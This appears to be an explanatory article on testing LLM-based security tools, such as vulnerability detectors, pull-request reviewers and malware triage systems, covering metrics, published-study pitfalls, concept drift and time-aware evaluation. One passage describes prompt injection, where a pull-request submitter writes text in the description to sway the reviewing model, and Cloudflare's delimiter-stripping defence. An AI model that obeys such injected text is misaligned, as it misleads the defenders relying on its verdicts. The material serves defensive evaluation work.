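# Evaluating language model security tools against adaptive adversaries over time

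## What these tools do and what it means to test them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text in reply to text. It is trained on very large amounts of text, usually including computer code. Security companies now use LLMs to look for flaws in software and to judge whether unfamiliar files are dangerous. An *LLM analyser* is a security tool that uses an LLM to judge whether code is vulnerable or a file is malicious. Its *verdict* is its output on one sample, such as malicious, benign, vulnerable or safe.

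Vulnerable code contains a flaw, usually accidental, that an attacker could exploit. Malicious code is written to do harm. The difference matters for testing because the author of a malicious file has a strong reason to disguise it, while most people who write vulnerable code would want to know about the flaw.

### Four kinds of analyser

*Vulnerability detectors* search source code, the human-readable form of a program, for exploitable flaws. Most research tests whether they can tell if a piece of code is vulnerable. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies, and 156 of them used this yes-or-no task. In 90, the detector had to identify the type of flaw, and in 27 it had to check for one named type. Some studies used more than one of these tasks. Commercial products do more.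 OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a tool that first drafts an account of what a project trusts and where it is exposed, then searches for flaws, tries where possible to reproduce them in an isolated environment, and proposes a patch.

*Pull-request reviewers* examine proposed changes to a shared codebase before anyone merges them. They are already common. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company's own reviewer carries out more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. Security is often a small part of the job. At the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, up to seven specialised models review each change, and the security specialist produced 11,985 of the 159,103 findings in one month, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The monitoring company Datadog built a reviewer specifically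 to spot malicious intent in pull requests, which means treating the submitter as a possible attacker.

*Malicious-package scanners* apply the same idea to packages, the bundles of reusable code that developers download from public registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). Datadog has worked on extending its reviewer to packages. *Malware triage assistants* sort unknown files into those to clear, those to flag and those that need a closer look. One example is Code Insight from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with more than 70 antivirus engines. *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes another, which runs an uploaded file, returns a verdict with an explanation, and on request advises the analyst on containment.

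### One file, from submission to action

*TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) presents a research pipeline for triaging Windows programs of unknown origin. Software first decompiles the program, turning machine code back into something like source code, and extracts metadata such as the list of system functions the program imports. The decompiled code is usually far too long to read in full. The average program in the study had about 1,000 functions, and the pipeline examined about 40 of them.

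A fixed formula, with no language model involved, chooses where to start. It favours long functions, functions that call many others, and functions at the edge of the program's internal structure that call the operating system. The language model then reads each selected function and records a summary, a suspicion score between zero and one, and the strongest innocent explanations. It can request up to 30 more functions. In the last stage, it can only reread its own notes. It then returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, and the file is respectively cleared, escalated to deeper analysis or flagged.

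The selection step mattered a good deal. In development tests, letting the model read beyond the first selection corrected 30 false alarms and introduced 11, but it did not reliably recover malware that the selection had missed. If nothing in the first selection looks odd, the model has no indication of where to look next. A test of the language model alone, on code that a researcher has already picked out, would not expose this failure.

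Other pipelines differ in what they extract and in what produces the verdict. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes how Code Insight condenses an Apple program into entry points, text strings and function summaries, then calls the model once for an answer. Some tools run the file in a *sandbox*, an isolated machine that logs behaviour, and give the log to the model. A simplified log in *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a set of malware questions for testing language models, lists the chain of processes around a file called invoice_scanner.exe, the code libraries loaded and the files the program created. In *MARS* (2026), the model outputs only claims of predefined types about what the program appears to do, and a fixed scoring policy turns those claims into a verdict.

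The attacker controls most of what reaches the model, which in the Windows example means the code, the text inside it and much of the metadata. The defender's software writes the sandbox log, but the log records behaviour that the attacker chose, and some malware stays idle when it detects a sandbox. The defender controls the instructions in the prompt, the choice of model, the selection formula and the rule that links a verdict to an action.

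The submitter of a pull request writes both the code and the description. Cloudflare's system copies the description into the prompt of the model that coordinates the review, and specialised models read the changed code from separate files. This makes *prompt injection* possible, in which someone places text in the material under analysis to influence the language model that reads it. Cloudflare therefore deletes any text in the description that imitates the markers separating the submitter's words from the system's. GitHub's reviewer also reads linked issues and other pull requests, so more people can put text in front of the model. A package author similarly chooses the package's name and description. The evidence needed to catch a deceptive name may lie outside the package, for instance in download figures showing which popular package the name imitates.

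A tool's final action matters as much as its verdict. Cloudflare's reviewer blocks a change for any critical finding, but it approves an otherwise clean change that has a single warning. An evaluation that counts every warning as a catch would credit this system with stopping code that it let through. A human can also override the reviewer, which happened on 0.6% of changes in the first month.

### How this differs from an older malware classifier

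Machine-learning classifiers for malware existed long before LLMs. A typical one converts a file into a fixed list of numbers describing features such as its size, how often each byte value appears and which functions it imports. It learns from labelled examples which combinations indicate malware. The tester knows which files were used for training, can keep a copy of the trained classifier indefinitely, and gets the same score each time they run it on the same file.

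An LLM analyser differs from this in several ways. It reads natural language, so a comment, a variable name or a reassuring description can affect the verdict without changing what the program does. Its provider usually does not disclose the training data, so the tester cannot be sure whether the model was trained on the test files and their labels. It can also refuse to answer. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), which announces a vulnerability detector, notes that the underlying model has safeguards that automatically block requests that suggest high-risk cyber activity, and a request to analyse malware can resemble such activity. Finally, the provider can update or withdraw the model without renaming the product.

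The answers are also not fully repeatable. Sava and colleagues ran one model three times on the same 200 files, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the runs agreed on 91% of verdicts.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict has four possible outcomes. For malware, a *true positive* is a malicious file that the tool flags, and a *false negative* is one that it clears. A *false positive* is a harmless file that the tool flags, and a *true negative* is one that it clears. Before building their own detector in *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro sandbox logs from 500 malicious and 500 benign Windows programs. The model's verdicts were as follows.

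| | Flagged as malicious | Cleared as benign | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 481 (true positives) | 16 (false negatives) | 3 | 500 |
| Benign files | 44 (false positives) | 456 (true negatives) | 0 | 500 |

*Recall* is the share of malicious or vulnerable samples that the tool flags, here 481 out of 500, or 96.2%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless samples that it flags, here 44 out of 500, or 8.8%. *Precision* is the share of flagged samples that are malicious or vulnerable, here 481 out of 525, or 91.6%. *Accuracy* is the share of all samples that get the right verdict, here 93.7%. Saul and colleagues judged the false positive rate too high for practical use, because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones in real feeds, which would make precision much lower there.

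The provider's content filter blocked the output for the three files without a verdict. Counting them as flagged would raise recall to 96.8%. That difference is small, but the way a third category is counted can change a result substantially. When Sava and colleagues counted only "malicious" verdicts as flags, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a recall of 60.3% and a false positive rate of 21.0%. When they also counted "suspicious" verdicts, the same outputs gave a recall of 96.7% and a false positive rate of 66.7%.

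Recall and precision often differ. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with five styles of prompt and up to three randomness settings. The models caught most malicious packages but raised many false alarms, with recall below one half in only 1.6% of configurations and precision below one half in 51%. The style of prompt also had a large effect, so a test evaluates the model and its prompt together. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the detection scores are based on 103 files, ten of them malicious, and a single missed file lowers recall by ten percentage points.

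Results from live use rarely allow all of these calculations. Quintero and colleagues ran Code Insight on 9,981 Apple programs that reached VirusTotal for the first time on one day in October 2025. Code Insight flagged 164 of them, while antivirus engines together flagged 67, and manual review confirmed several pieces of malware that every engine had missed. In one false positive, Code Insight correctly described the behaviour of a component of a legitimate programming tool but judged it malicious. Quintero and colleagues do not report how many of the thousands of unflagged files were malicious, so recall is unknown.

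### Why results change after release

*Concept drift* is change over time in the samples a tool receives, or in how their features relate to the correct verdict. Existing malware families evolve, new ones appear, and legitimate software changes too. In the Windows malware that Saul and colleagues studied, families absent from the September 2019 training data made up 3.4% of malicious samples in October 2019 and 15.1% in September 2020. Much of this change would happen even if a particular analyser did not exist.

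An *adaptive attacker* changes the attack to suit the tool, often after seeing its responses. Graziano and colleagues reported in 2015 that malware developers often submitted early versions of their programs to public scanners and used the results to revise the code until nothing detected it. Researchers commonly call this concept drift too, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary drift in files collected from the wild. Testing needs to separate them because ordinary drift tends to unfold over months, and old data can give some idea of its pace, whereas an attacker with access to the tool may find a version that evades detection in an afternoon, without changing anything the malware does.

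The tool itself also changes over time. Anthropic launched Claude Security in April 2026 on its Claude Opus 4.7 model, but the later product page, *Claude Security*, names the more capable Claude Mythos instead. OpenAI reports that false positive rates fell by more than half during Codex Security's trial period. A tool can also revert to an older model, as Cloudflare's reviewer does automatically when a model is overloaded. Switching models can greatly change the results. When Sava and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 26B in otherwise identical pipelines, the two models gave the same verdict on only 48.2% of the 600 test files.

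A single accuracy figure combines all of this. If the tool in the table, which was right on 937 files out of 1,000 at release, is right on 880 out of a fresh 1,000 a year later, the 57 extra errors might be malware from new families, old malware disguised to evade this tool, or harmless files that an updated model has started to flag. Each cause needs a different fix. A steady score is no more informative, because improvements to the model can hide attackers' gains against it. Even at release, 93.7% accuracy could have meant 63 missed pieces of malware and no false alarms.

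To tell the causes apart, a tester has to change one thing at a time. Running the old and new versions of the tool on the same files isolates the effect of the update, provided the newer model did not see those files in training. Running one version on the same malware before and after an attacker disguises it isolates the effect of the attack. To measure drift, a tester needs to keep one exact, dated version of the model, called a *model snapshot*, and run it on samples from successive periods, though attackers may already have adapted some of the recent samples. Keeping a snapshot is not always possible. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during an experiment by Saul and colleagues, who had to continue with Gemini 3.1.

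## Common mistakes in published evaluations

A test of one fixed tool on one fixed set of files can still produce a misleading score. Two groups of researchers reviewed published security studies to see how often this happens, and both found problems in every paper they read.

### Two audits

The older audit, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), covers machine learning in general. Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences, on subjects such as malware detection, vulnerability discovery and network intrusion. They looked for ten pitfalls, or flaws in method that can undermine a result. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present to settle any disputes. The later journal version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), gives the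 share of papers with each pitfall.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The samples do not represent what the tool would meet in use | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training draws on information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Testing stays in the laboratory, with no discussion of practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The scores ignore the needs of the application, such as few false alarms | 33% |
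| Spurious correlations | The model learns cues unrelated to the security problem | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The study compares the tool with few or no alternatives | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The study ignores attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | The answers used for training or scoring are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | The tool's final settings depend on the test set | 10% |
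| Base rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |

These figures leave out papers in which a pitfall affected only part of the work. Including them raises sampling bias to 90%, data snooping to 73%, and inappropriate threat models to more than 50%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The reviewers chose the 30 papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages are a rough guide. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and the 49 who replied all agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall.

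*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar audit for LLMs. It covers 72 papers published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. In each paper, an LLM was essential, either as a tool for a security task or as the target of attack. Fifteen researchers shared the work of checking the papers for nine pitfalls. Two of them reviewed each paper independently and then compared notes, and only 25 of the 648 judgements had to go to a larger group. The table counts the papers in which each pitfall was present throughout.

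| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact model | 53 |
| Data leakage | Training includes test samples or other information unavailable in practice | 15 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, so part of it is missing | 14 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The paper extends findings to models it did not test | 14 |
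| Prompt sensitivity | The prompt never varies, or is inadequate for the task | 13 |
| Model collapse | The model trains on other models' output, which can degrade it | 10 |
| LLM-generated label inaccuracy | An LLM assigns the labels and nobody checks them | 8 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on cues unrelated to the task | 4 |
| Data poisoning | Training data comes from the internet without checks for tampering | 3 |

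Every paper had at least one pitfall in full or in part. Some totals rise sharply when partial and likely cases are included. For example, spurious correlations go from 4 papers to 22. Data leakage reaches 47 papers, mostly because reviewers could rarely see what a model had been trained on and had to judge from dates. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that were at least likely to be present, and none discussed model ambiguity. Papers on repairing and detecting vulnerabilities had more pitfalls on average than papers on the other four topics.

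The two audits do not show whether practice is getting better or worse, because they used different lists of pitfalls and chose papers differently. The presence of a pitfall also does not show how far a score is off. To learn that, researchers have to correct the flaw and measure again, or show that a high score is possible without the skill the test is meant to measure. Both groups did this for some pitfalls. Evertz and colleagues, for example, ran experiments on data leakage, truncation, and differences between model versions.

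### Samples from the wrong places

Android malware research often uses AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of apps drawn at random from it come from Google Play, but most of the apps flagged by many antivirus engines come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who selects clean and flagged apps without checking their origin will therefore get harmless apps mostly from one store and malicious apps mostly from others.

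Arp and colleagues measured how a malware classifier's score depends on which stores its apps come from. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% with the features of DREBIN, a well-known detector, and from 88.3% to 73.4% with those of another detector. DREBIN's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in every eleven apps were harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com. The classifier had partly learned to recognise the store, and an attacker can imitate such a cue without changing what the malware does.

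A score from a single vulnerability dataset is also weak evidence about how a detector will perform on code from elsewhere. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) trained four detectors on each of four datasets and tested every version on all four. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either is low. LineVul, a detector built on a small language model for code, scored 0.91 when trained and tested on BigVul, a large collection of functions from real projects. The same trained model scored 0.13, 0.02 and zero on the other three datasets. The datasets differ in origin, size, labelling and share of vulnerable code, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the drop.

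For an LLM analyser, the simplest precaution is to take harmless and malicious samples from the same source and period. If no single source is adequate, Arp and colleagues suggest building several test sets and analysing each separately, rather than merging incompatible sources into one.

### Wrong labels

Many vulnerability datasets are built by collecting patches for known flaws and automatically labelling the earlier version of every function they changed as vulnerable. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three widely used datasets and checked the labels by hand, which took two researchers more than 150 hours. The label was right for 65 functions from DiverseVul, 47 from Devign and 39 from BigVul.

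Many of the errors came from functions that changed only because another function did. Fixing a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a reserved area of memory, may require every function that calls the faulty one to pass it a buffer size, so the patch also changes callers that had nothing wrong with them. Other functions had only cosmetic edits. In Devign, over half of the wrong labels came from patches that did not fix a vulnerability, because the builders found patches by searching patch descriptions for security-related words.

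Label errors this common change what a recall score measures. All 100 functions in the BigVul sample are labeled vulnerable, but only 39 are, so a perfect detector would get a recall of 39%. A detector with a recall of 90% would have to flag at least 51 functions for some reason other than a flaw. The manual labels are not perfect either, as the two researchers initially agreed on only 82% of the functions.

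Risse and colleagues then found that an expert could not recognise any of the 151 real vulnerabilities from the function alone. For example, one function in DiverseVul divides by a number that its caller supplies. The program crashes if that number is zero, but whether it can be zero depends on code elsewhere. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, the researchers could also devise surrounding code that would make them vulnerable. Yet in 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed from leading venues, the task was to judge a function in isolation. A commercial tool that searches a whole project can look up the missing information, so a benchmark of single functions tests a different and sometimes impossible task.

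Malware labels often come from the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, which sometimes disagree with each other and change their verdicts over time. Treating these labels as the truth also penalises a tool for detecting malware that the engines miss. For example, malware that only Code Insight caught would have been counted as false positives. Arp and colleagues warn against removing files with uncertain labels from test data, since a tool in use has to deal with ambiguous files too.

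### Irrelevant cues and weak baselines

A model can get good scores from patterns that have nothing to do with security. Arp and colleagues found such patterns in the data for VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for buffer flaws. Of 116 buffers with a size of 32, for instance, 115 were in code labelled safe. They also found that brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers were among the parts of the input that most influenced the network.

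"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" compared VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerable code, with a much simpler model that only registers which short runs of symbols occur in the code. At a false positive rate of 2.9% for both, the simple model found 96.3% of the vulnerable samples and VulDeePecker found 81.8%, although the simple model was about 18 times smaller. Without such a baseline, a study could easily conclude that the network understands code, even though the task doesn't require it.

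Risse and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone, ignoring word order. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published detector had 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, against 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored 0.11, against 0.48, so that dataset may contain fewer shortcuts. The published detectors' scores on BigVul and Devign are therefore poor evidence that they use anything more than word counts, though these results don't prove that they rely on word counts.

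Network data can be just as easy to classify. Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of several neural networks, computes 115 features for each packet. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in ten-second windows. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. In the test recording, ordinary traffic appeared to stop when the attack began.

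A more direct way to check whether a detector relies on irrelevant cues is to show it a vulnerable function and its patched version separately. The two are nearly identical, so a detector that responds to the project, the coding style or the general subject will tend to give both the same verdict. Evertz and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM detectors with top benchmark scores could not tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. The usual measure is *pairwise accuracy*, which counts a pair as correct only if the detector flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) describes it as a stricter test than scores for individual functions.

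Lu and Lagaisse assembled 263 such pairs from 200 recent flaws in Linux and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser. They tested four LLMs whose parameters anyone can download, each with three styles of prompt, and none got more than 6% of the pairs right. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% right. The models scored below that because they mostly gave both versions the same verdict. The models were fairly small, were released before May 2025 and saw one function at a time, so the figures should not be applied to current commercial tools.

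The pair test also identifies tools that look robust only because they flag safe code along with vulnerable code. A version of LineVul trained on Devign flagged all the vulnerable functions, for a recall of 100%, but got no pairs right because it flagged all the patched versions too. An attacker trying to get a "safe" verdict from that detector would probably fail, so it would look highly robust in a study that counted only successful evasions.

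### Truncated input

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words, symbols or fragments of words. Its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take at once, and software often cuts off text that does not fit. Of the 15 vulnerability detection papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, eight used at least one model with a window of 512 tokens or fewer.

Truncating functions to 512 tokens would remove code from about half of those labelled vulnerable in Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. Of the 37,409 functions, 18,907 were longer than 512 tokens, 11,071 exceeded 1,024 and 5,088 exceeded 2,048. In one documented case, the line that causes the flaw lies entirely outside a 512-token window, so a detector limited to that window would get credit for flagging the function without having received the flawed line.

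VulDeePecker cut its samples to 50 tokens and replaced specific numbers with placeholders. Either step can remove the size of a buffer, and without the size it may be impossible to tell whether the data fits. The sample's label is then based on code that is missing from the model's input.

Current models have far larger context windows, and a single function rarely fills one. Whole programs and long sandbox logs still can, and some tools, like the Windows pipeline of Sava and colleagues, deliberately give the model only a selection. When such a tool misses a malicious file, the tester needs to check whether the harmful part reached the model, because a better model would not help if the selection left that part out.

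### Rare malware and false alarms

The *base rate* is the share of malicious or vulnerable samples among everything the tool examines in use. Test sets are often half malicious, while in real use the share may be 1% or far less. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on this share, but precision does:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

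Suppose a tool examines one million files, 1% of them malicious. The table applies two pairs of rates from Saul and colleagues, one for Gemini's verdicts alone and one for their full system, Trident.

| | Gemini alone | Trident |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| False positive rate | 8.8% | 0.03% |
| Malicious files flagged, of 10,000 | 9,620 | 9,640 |
| Harmless files flagged, of 990,000 | 87,120 | 297 |
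| Precision | 9.9% | 97.0% |

Gemini alone has almost the same recall as Trident, but nine out of ten of its alarms would be false, even though its precision on the balanced test was 91.6%. If only 0.1% of the files were malicious, precision would fall to about 1% for Gemini alone and 76% for Trident.

Accuracy hides the problem because, in the example, a tool that cleared every file would be right on 99% of them, while Gemini alone would be right on 91%. In Lu and Lagaisse's tests on BigVul, where about 6% of functions are labelled vulnerable, one detector had an accuracy of 94.4% but an F1 score of 0.002 because it found almost none of the vulnerable functions.

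A very low false positive rate is also hard to establish. At a rate of 0.03%, a test with 500 harmless files would usually produce no false alarms. But that result is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which in the example would mean nearly 6,000 false alarms instead of 297. To support a claim of 0.03%, a tester needs tens of thousands of harmless files.

### Project Ire on known and unknown files

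Project Ire is a Microsoft prototype in which language models operate decompilers and other analysis tools, record the evidence they find and return a verdict of malicious or benign. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, published in August 2025, reports results for both an easy and a hard set of files.

| | Public Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
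| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers have used, and the harmless ones from Windows Update. The hard set contained nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify and that were awaiting expert review. All of them dated from after the models' *training cut-off*, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing.

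The fall in recall from 0.83 to 0.26 has several possible causes. The harmless and malicious files in the driver test came from different places, as in the Android example, which may have provided easy cues. The models may also have seen public drivers, or descriptions of them, in training. The hard set excluded every file that another tool could classify, so 0.26 probably understates how much malware Project Ire would catch in an ordinary stream of files. The tests differ in too many ways to separate these effects.

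A tool's precision depends on how common malware is among the files it scans. Microsoft does not state the base rate in either test of Project Ire, but the published rates imply that roughly half the files were malicious in both. On that assumption, Project Ire caught about 500 malicious files in the hard set and missed about 1,500. Its precision of 0.89 may be realistic for that queue, where malware was common. If only 1% of files were malware, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 6%, and even the rates from the driver test would give only about 30%.

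Microsoft called performance on the hard files "moderate" but said the system's low rate of false alarms suggested potential for deployment. *Project Ire*, a later Microsoft page about the system, gives the precision and recall from the driver test but not the results on the hard files.

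## Testing on samples from later dates

The hard files in Microsoft's test of Project Ire were all newer than the models' training data. Many malware studies have instead pooled samples from several years and split them randomly into training and test sets. A common version is *ten-fold cross-validation*, in which the tester splits the samples into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been the test set.

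A random split lets the classifier train on samples newer than the ones it is tested on. Malware comes in families of closely related variants, and a random split usually puts at least one member of each family into the training set. The classifier may then be tested on a file from January 2015 after training on near-copies that appeared in June 2016. In real use, the training set contains no members of families that appear later.

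### TESSERACT's three rules

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) proposed three rules for testing malware classifiers over time. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on a newer detector, still treats these rules as the conditions for a valid test.

Every training sample must be older than every test sample. For an LLM analyser, the same rule applies to everything derived from data, including the examples in the prompt, the threshold for raising an alarm and any database of known malware that the tool consults. It also applies to the model's own training data, whose dates the tester often cannot check.

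Malicious and harmless samples must come from the same periods. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, a classifier can score well by telling new apps from old ones, for instance by checking whether they call functions that Android added recently.

The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. Only the test set has to meet this requirement, and developers may train on whatever mixture works best. MaMaDroid, a detector that looks for patterns in how an app calls Android's functions, had an F1 score of 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. In both cases, the training data was 90% malicious and came from the year before the test period. The score fell because F1 depends on precision, which drops when a smaller share of the test apps is malicious.

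### What the rules did to published scores

Pendlebury and colleagues applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps from AndroZoo, dated January 2014 to December 2016, of which 12,735 were malicious. In the realistic test, the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and classified apps from 2015 and 2016 without any update. The table gives F1 scores for DREBIN and MaMaDroid. Malware made up 10% of the apps throughout.

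| Choice of dates | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test on apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The detectors' ranking also changed. MaMaDroid reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 in a setting with 86% malware, and so looked like the best of the three detectors in the study. Under the rules it came last, and a neural network that uses DREBIN's features came first, with 0.64.

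Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the work with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. DREBIN and the neural network, DeepDrebin, scored 0.85 and 0.84 in cross-validation but averaged 0.50 and 0.49 over the four years after training. Taking malicious and harmless apps from different periods can make a tool look worse than it is, as well as better. In this dataset, it lowered DREBIN's score to 0.30, compared with 0.47 in the realistic setting.

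Drift was milder outside Android. A classifier for Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files averaged 0.97 over ten weeks. These figures aren't enough to establish how fast Windows and PDF malware change. Some of the Windows decline occurred because the dataset's builders deliberately added more elusive malware to the 2018 files, and ten weeks may be too short for much drift to appear in PDF files.

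### Area under time

To compare classifiers whose scores change from month to month, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced *area under time* (AUT). The tester divides the test data into N successive periods and calculates a score f, such as F1, for each. AUT is the average height of the line that joins these scores:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

This is the trapezoid rule for the area under a curve, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. Suppose a tool scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in four successive quarters. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, so AUT is 2.25 / 3 = 0.75. A tool that scores 0.75 in every quarter has the same AUT, as does one that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 in equal steps. A buyer would want to know whether a tool's performance is falling, steady or rising, so a report needs to show the full curve alongside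 the average.

The four-year averages of 0.50 and 0.49 also hide large changes over time. DREBIN's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. In three-month windows, it fell from 0.75 at the start to 0.31 just after the second year, recovered to 0.55 near the end, and then dropped to 0.14 in the final three months, which a study ending one quarter earlier would have missed.

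Some of these swings may come from periods with few samples. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 samples per period as a rule of thumb, and they attribute part of a drop at the end of their test to months with fewer apps.

Results also depend on the starting year. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, for four successive pairs of years. The table compares DREBIN with MalScan, a detector based on the network of function calls inside an app.

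| Training year → test year | DREBIN AUT | MalScan AUT |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 → 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2015 → 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2016 → 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2017 → 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A researcher who used only the last pair would conclude that MalScan was slightly better. Chow and colleagues call this effect "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits. DREBIN has a mean of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and MalScan has a mean of 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.16.

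Testing on later samples depends on accurate dates. Both versions of TESSERACT relied on a date stored inside each app, which matched the date of first submission to VirusTotal in a check of 25,000 apps. Chow and colleagues consider that internal date unreliable because attackers can edit it and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware also keeps circulating, so users may encounter a file long after it was built. To represent what a store's users encounter, Chow and colleagues recommend using the date the store published the app.

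### Retraining, expert labels and rejection

The tests described so far leave the classifier unchanged after training, whereas most developers would update theirs. Pendlebury and colleagues compared two ways of updating a classifier and one alternative to updating it. *Incremental retraining* adds every new sample, with its correct label, to the training data each month. In *active learning*, experts label only some of the new samples, in this study the apps the classifier was least certain about. With *rejection*, the classifier stays the same but can give no verdict on apps it is uncertain about, which are quarantined until someone inspects them.

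The table shows the results for DREBIN over 24 months. The manual work column is based on an estimate, cited by Pendlebury and colleagues, that an average company can label 80 samples a day.

| Response to drift | Apps to label | Apps in quarantine | Days of manual work | AUT (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.577 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps | 709 | 0 | 9 | 0.708 |
| Active learning, 5% | 3,589 | 0 | 45 | 0.782 |
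| Active learning, 25% | 17,989 | 0 | 225 | 0.821 |
| Incremental retraining | 71,988 | 0 | 900 | 0.818 |
| Rejection | 0 | 10,283 | 129 | 0.717 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the improvement of labelling all of them, and labelling a quarter did as well as full retraining. Full retraining would have taken an average company longer than the two-year test. Reporting only the AUT of 0.818 would therefore leave out that few companies could run such a service.

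Rejection scores about as well as light active learning, but its score leaves out the quarantined apps. About one app in seven was quarantined, and each still needed an inspection. A tool could raise its score by rejecting more hard cases, so evaluations have to report the number of rejections with the score. Rejection can also lower the score. For MaMaDroid, it quarantined 3,595 apps, and AUT fell from 0.317 to 0.280.

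Labels take time as well as labour. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts on a file settle only after about a year. An experiment that gives the classifier settled labels at the end of each month therefore gives it information that nobody had then. Vulnerability data has the same problem. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) points out that code considered safe one year may be considered vulnerable the next because someone has found a flaw in it. A realistic test would train on the labels as they stood at the time and score against the best labels available now.

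An update to an LLM analyser can be a new model version, a revised prompt or additions to a database of known malware. For each update, the tester should state how many expert judgements it used, how long they took to arrive, and which files the tool handled in the meantime.

### Where results stand

In recent tests, the performance of Android malware classifiers still fell steeply over time, even with regular updates. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten classifiers on apps from 2021 to 2024. Each classifier trained on 67,953 apps from 2021 and then received 400 new labels a month, with the apps to label chosen by uncertainty. The paper measured performance over the 30 months to December 2024.

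*DRMD*, which learns when to classify and when to abstain, had the best average F1 score, at 43.5%. Every classifier's F1 score fell over the period, by 0.81 to 1.61 percentage points per month, or roughly 10 to 19 points a year. These results are optimistic in one respect, because the experiment assumes that the 400 labels arrive immediately and are always correct.

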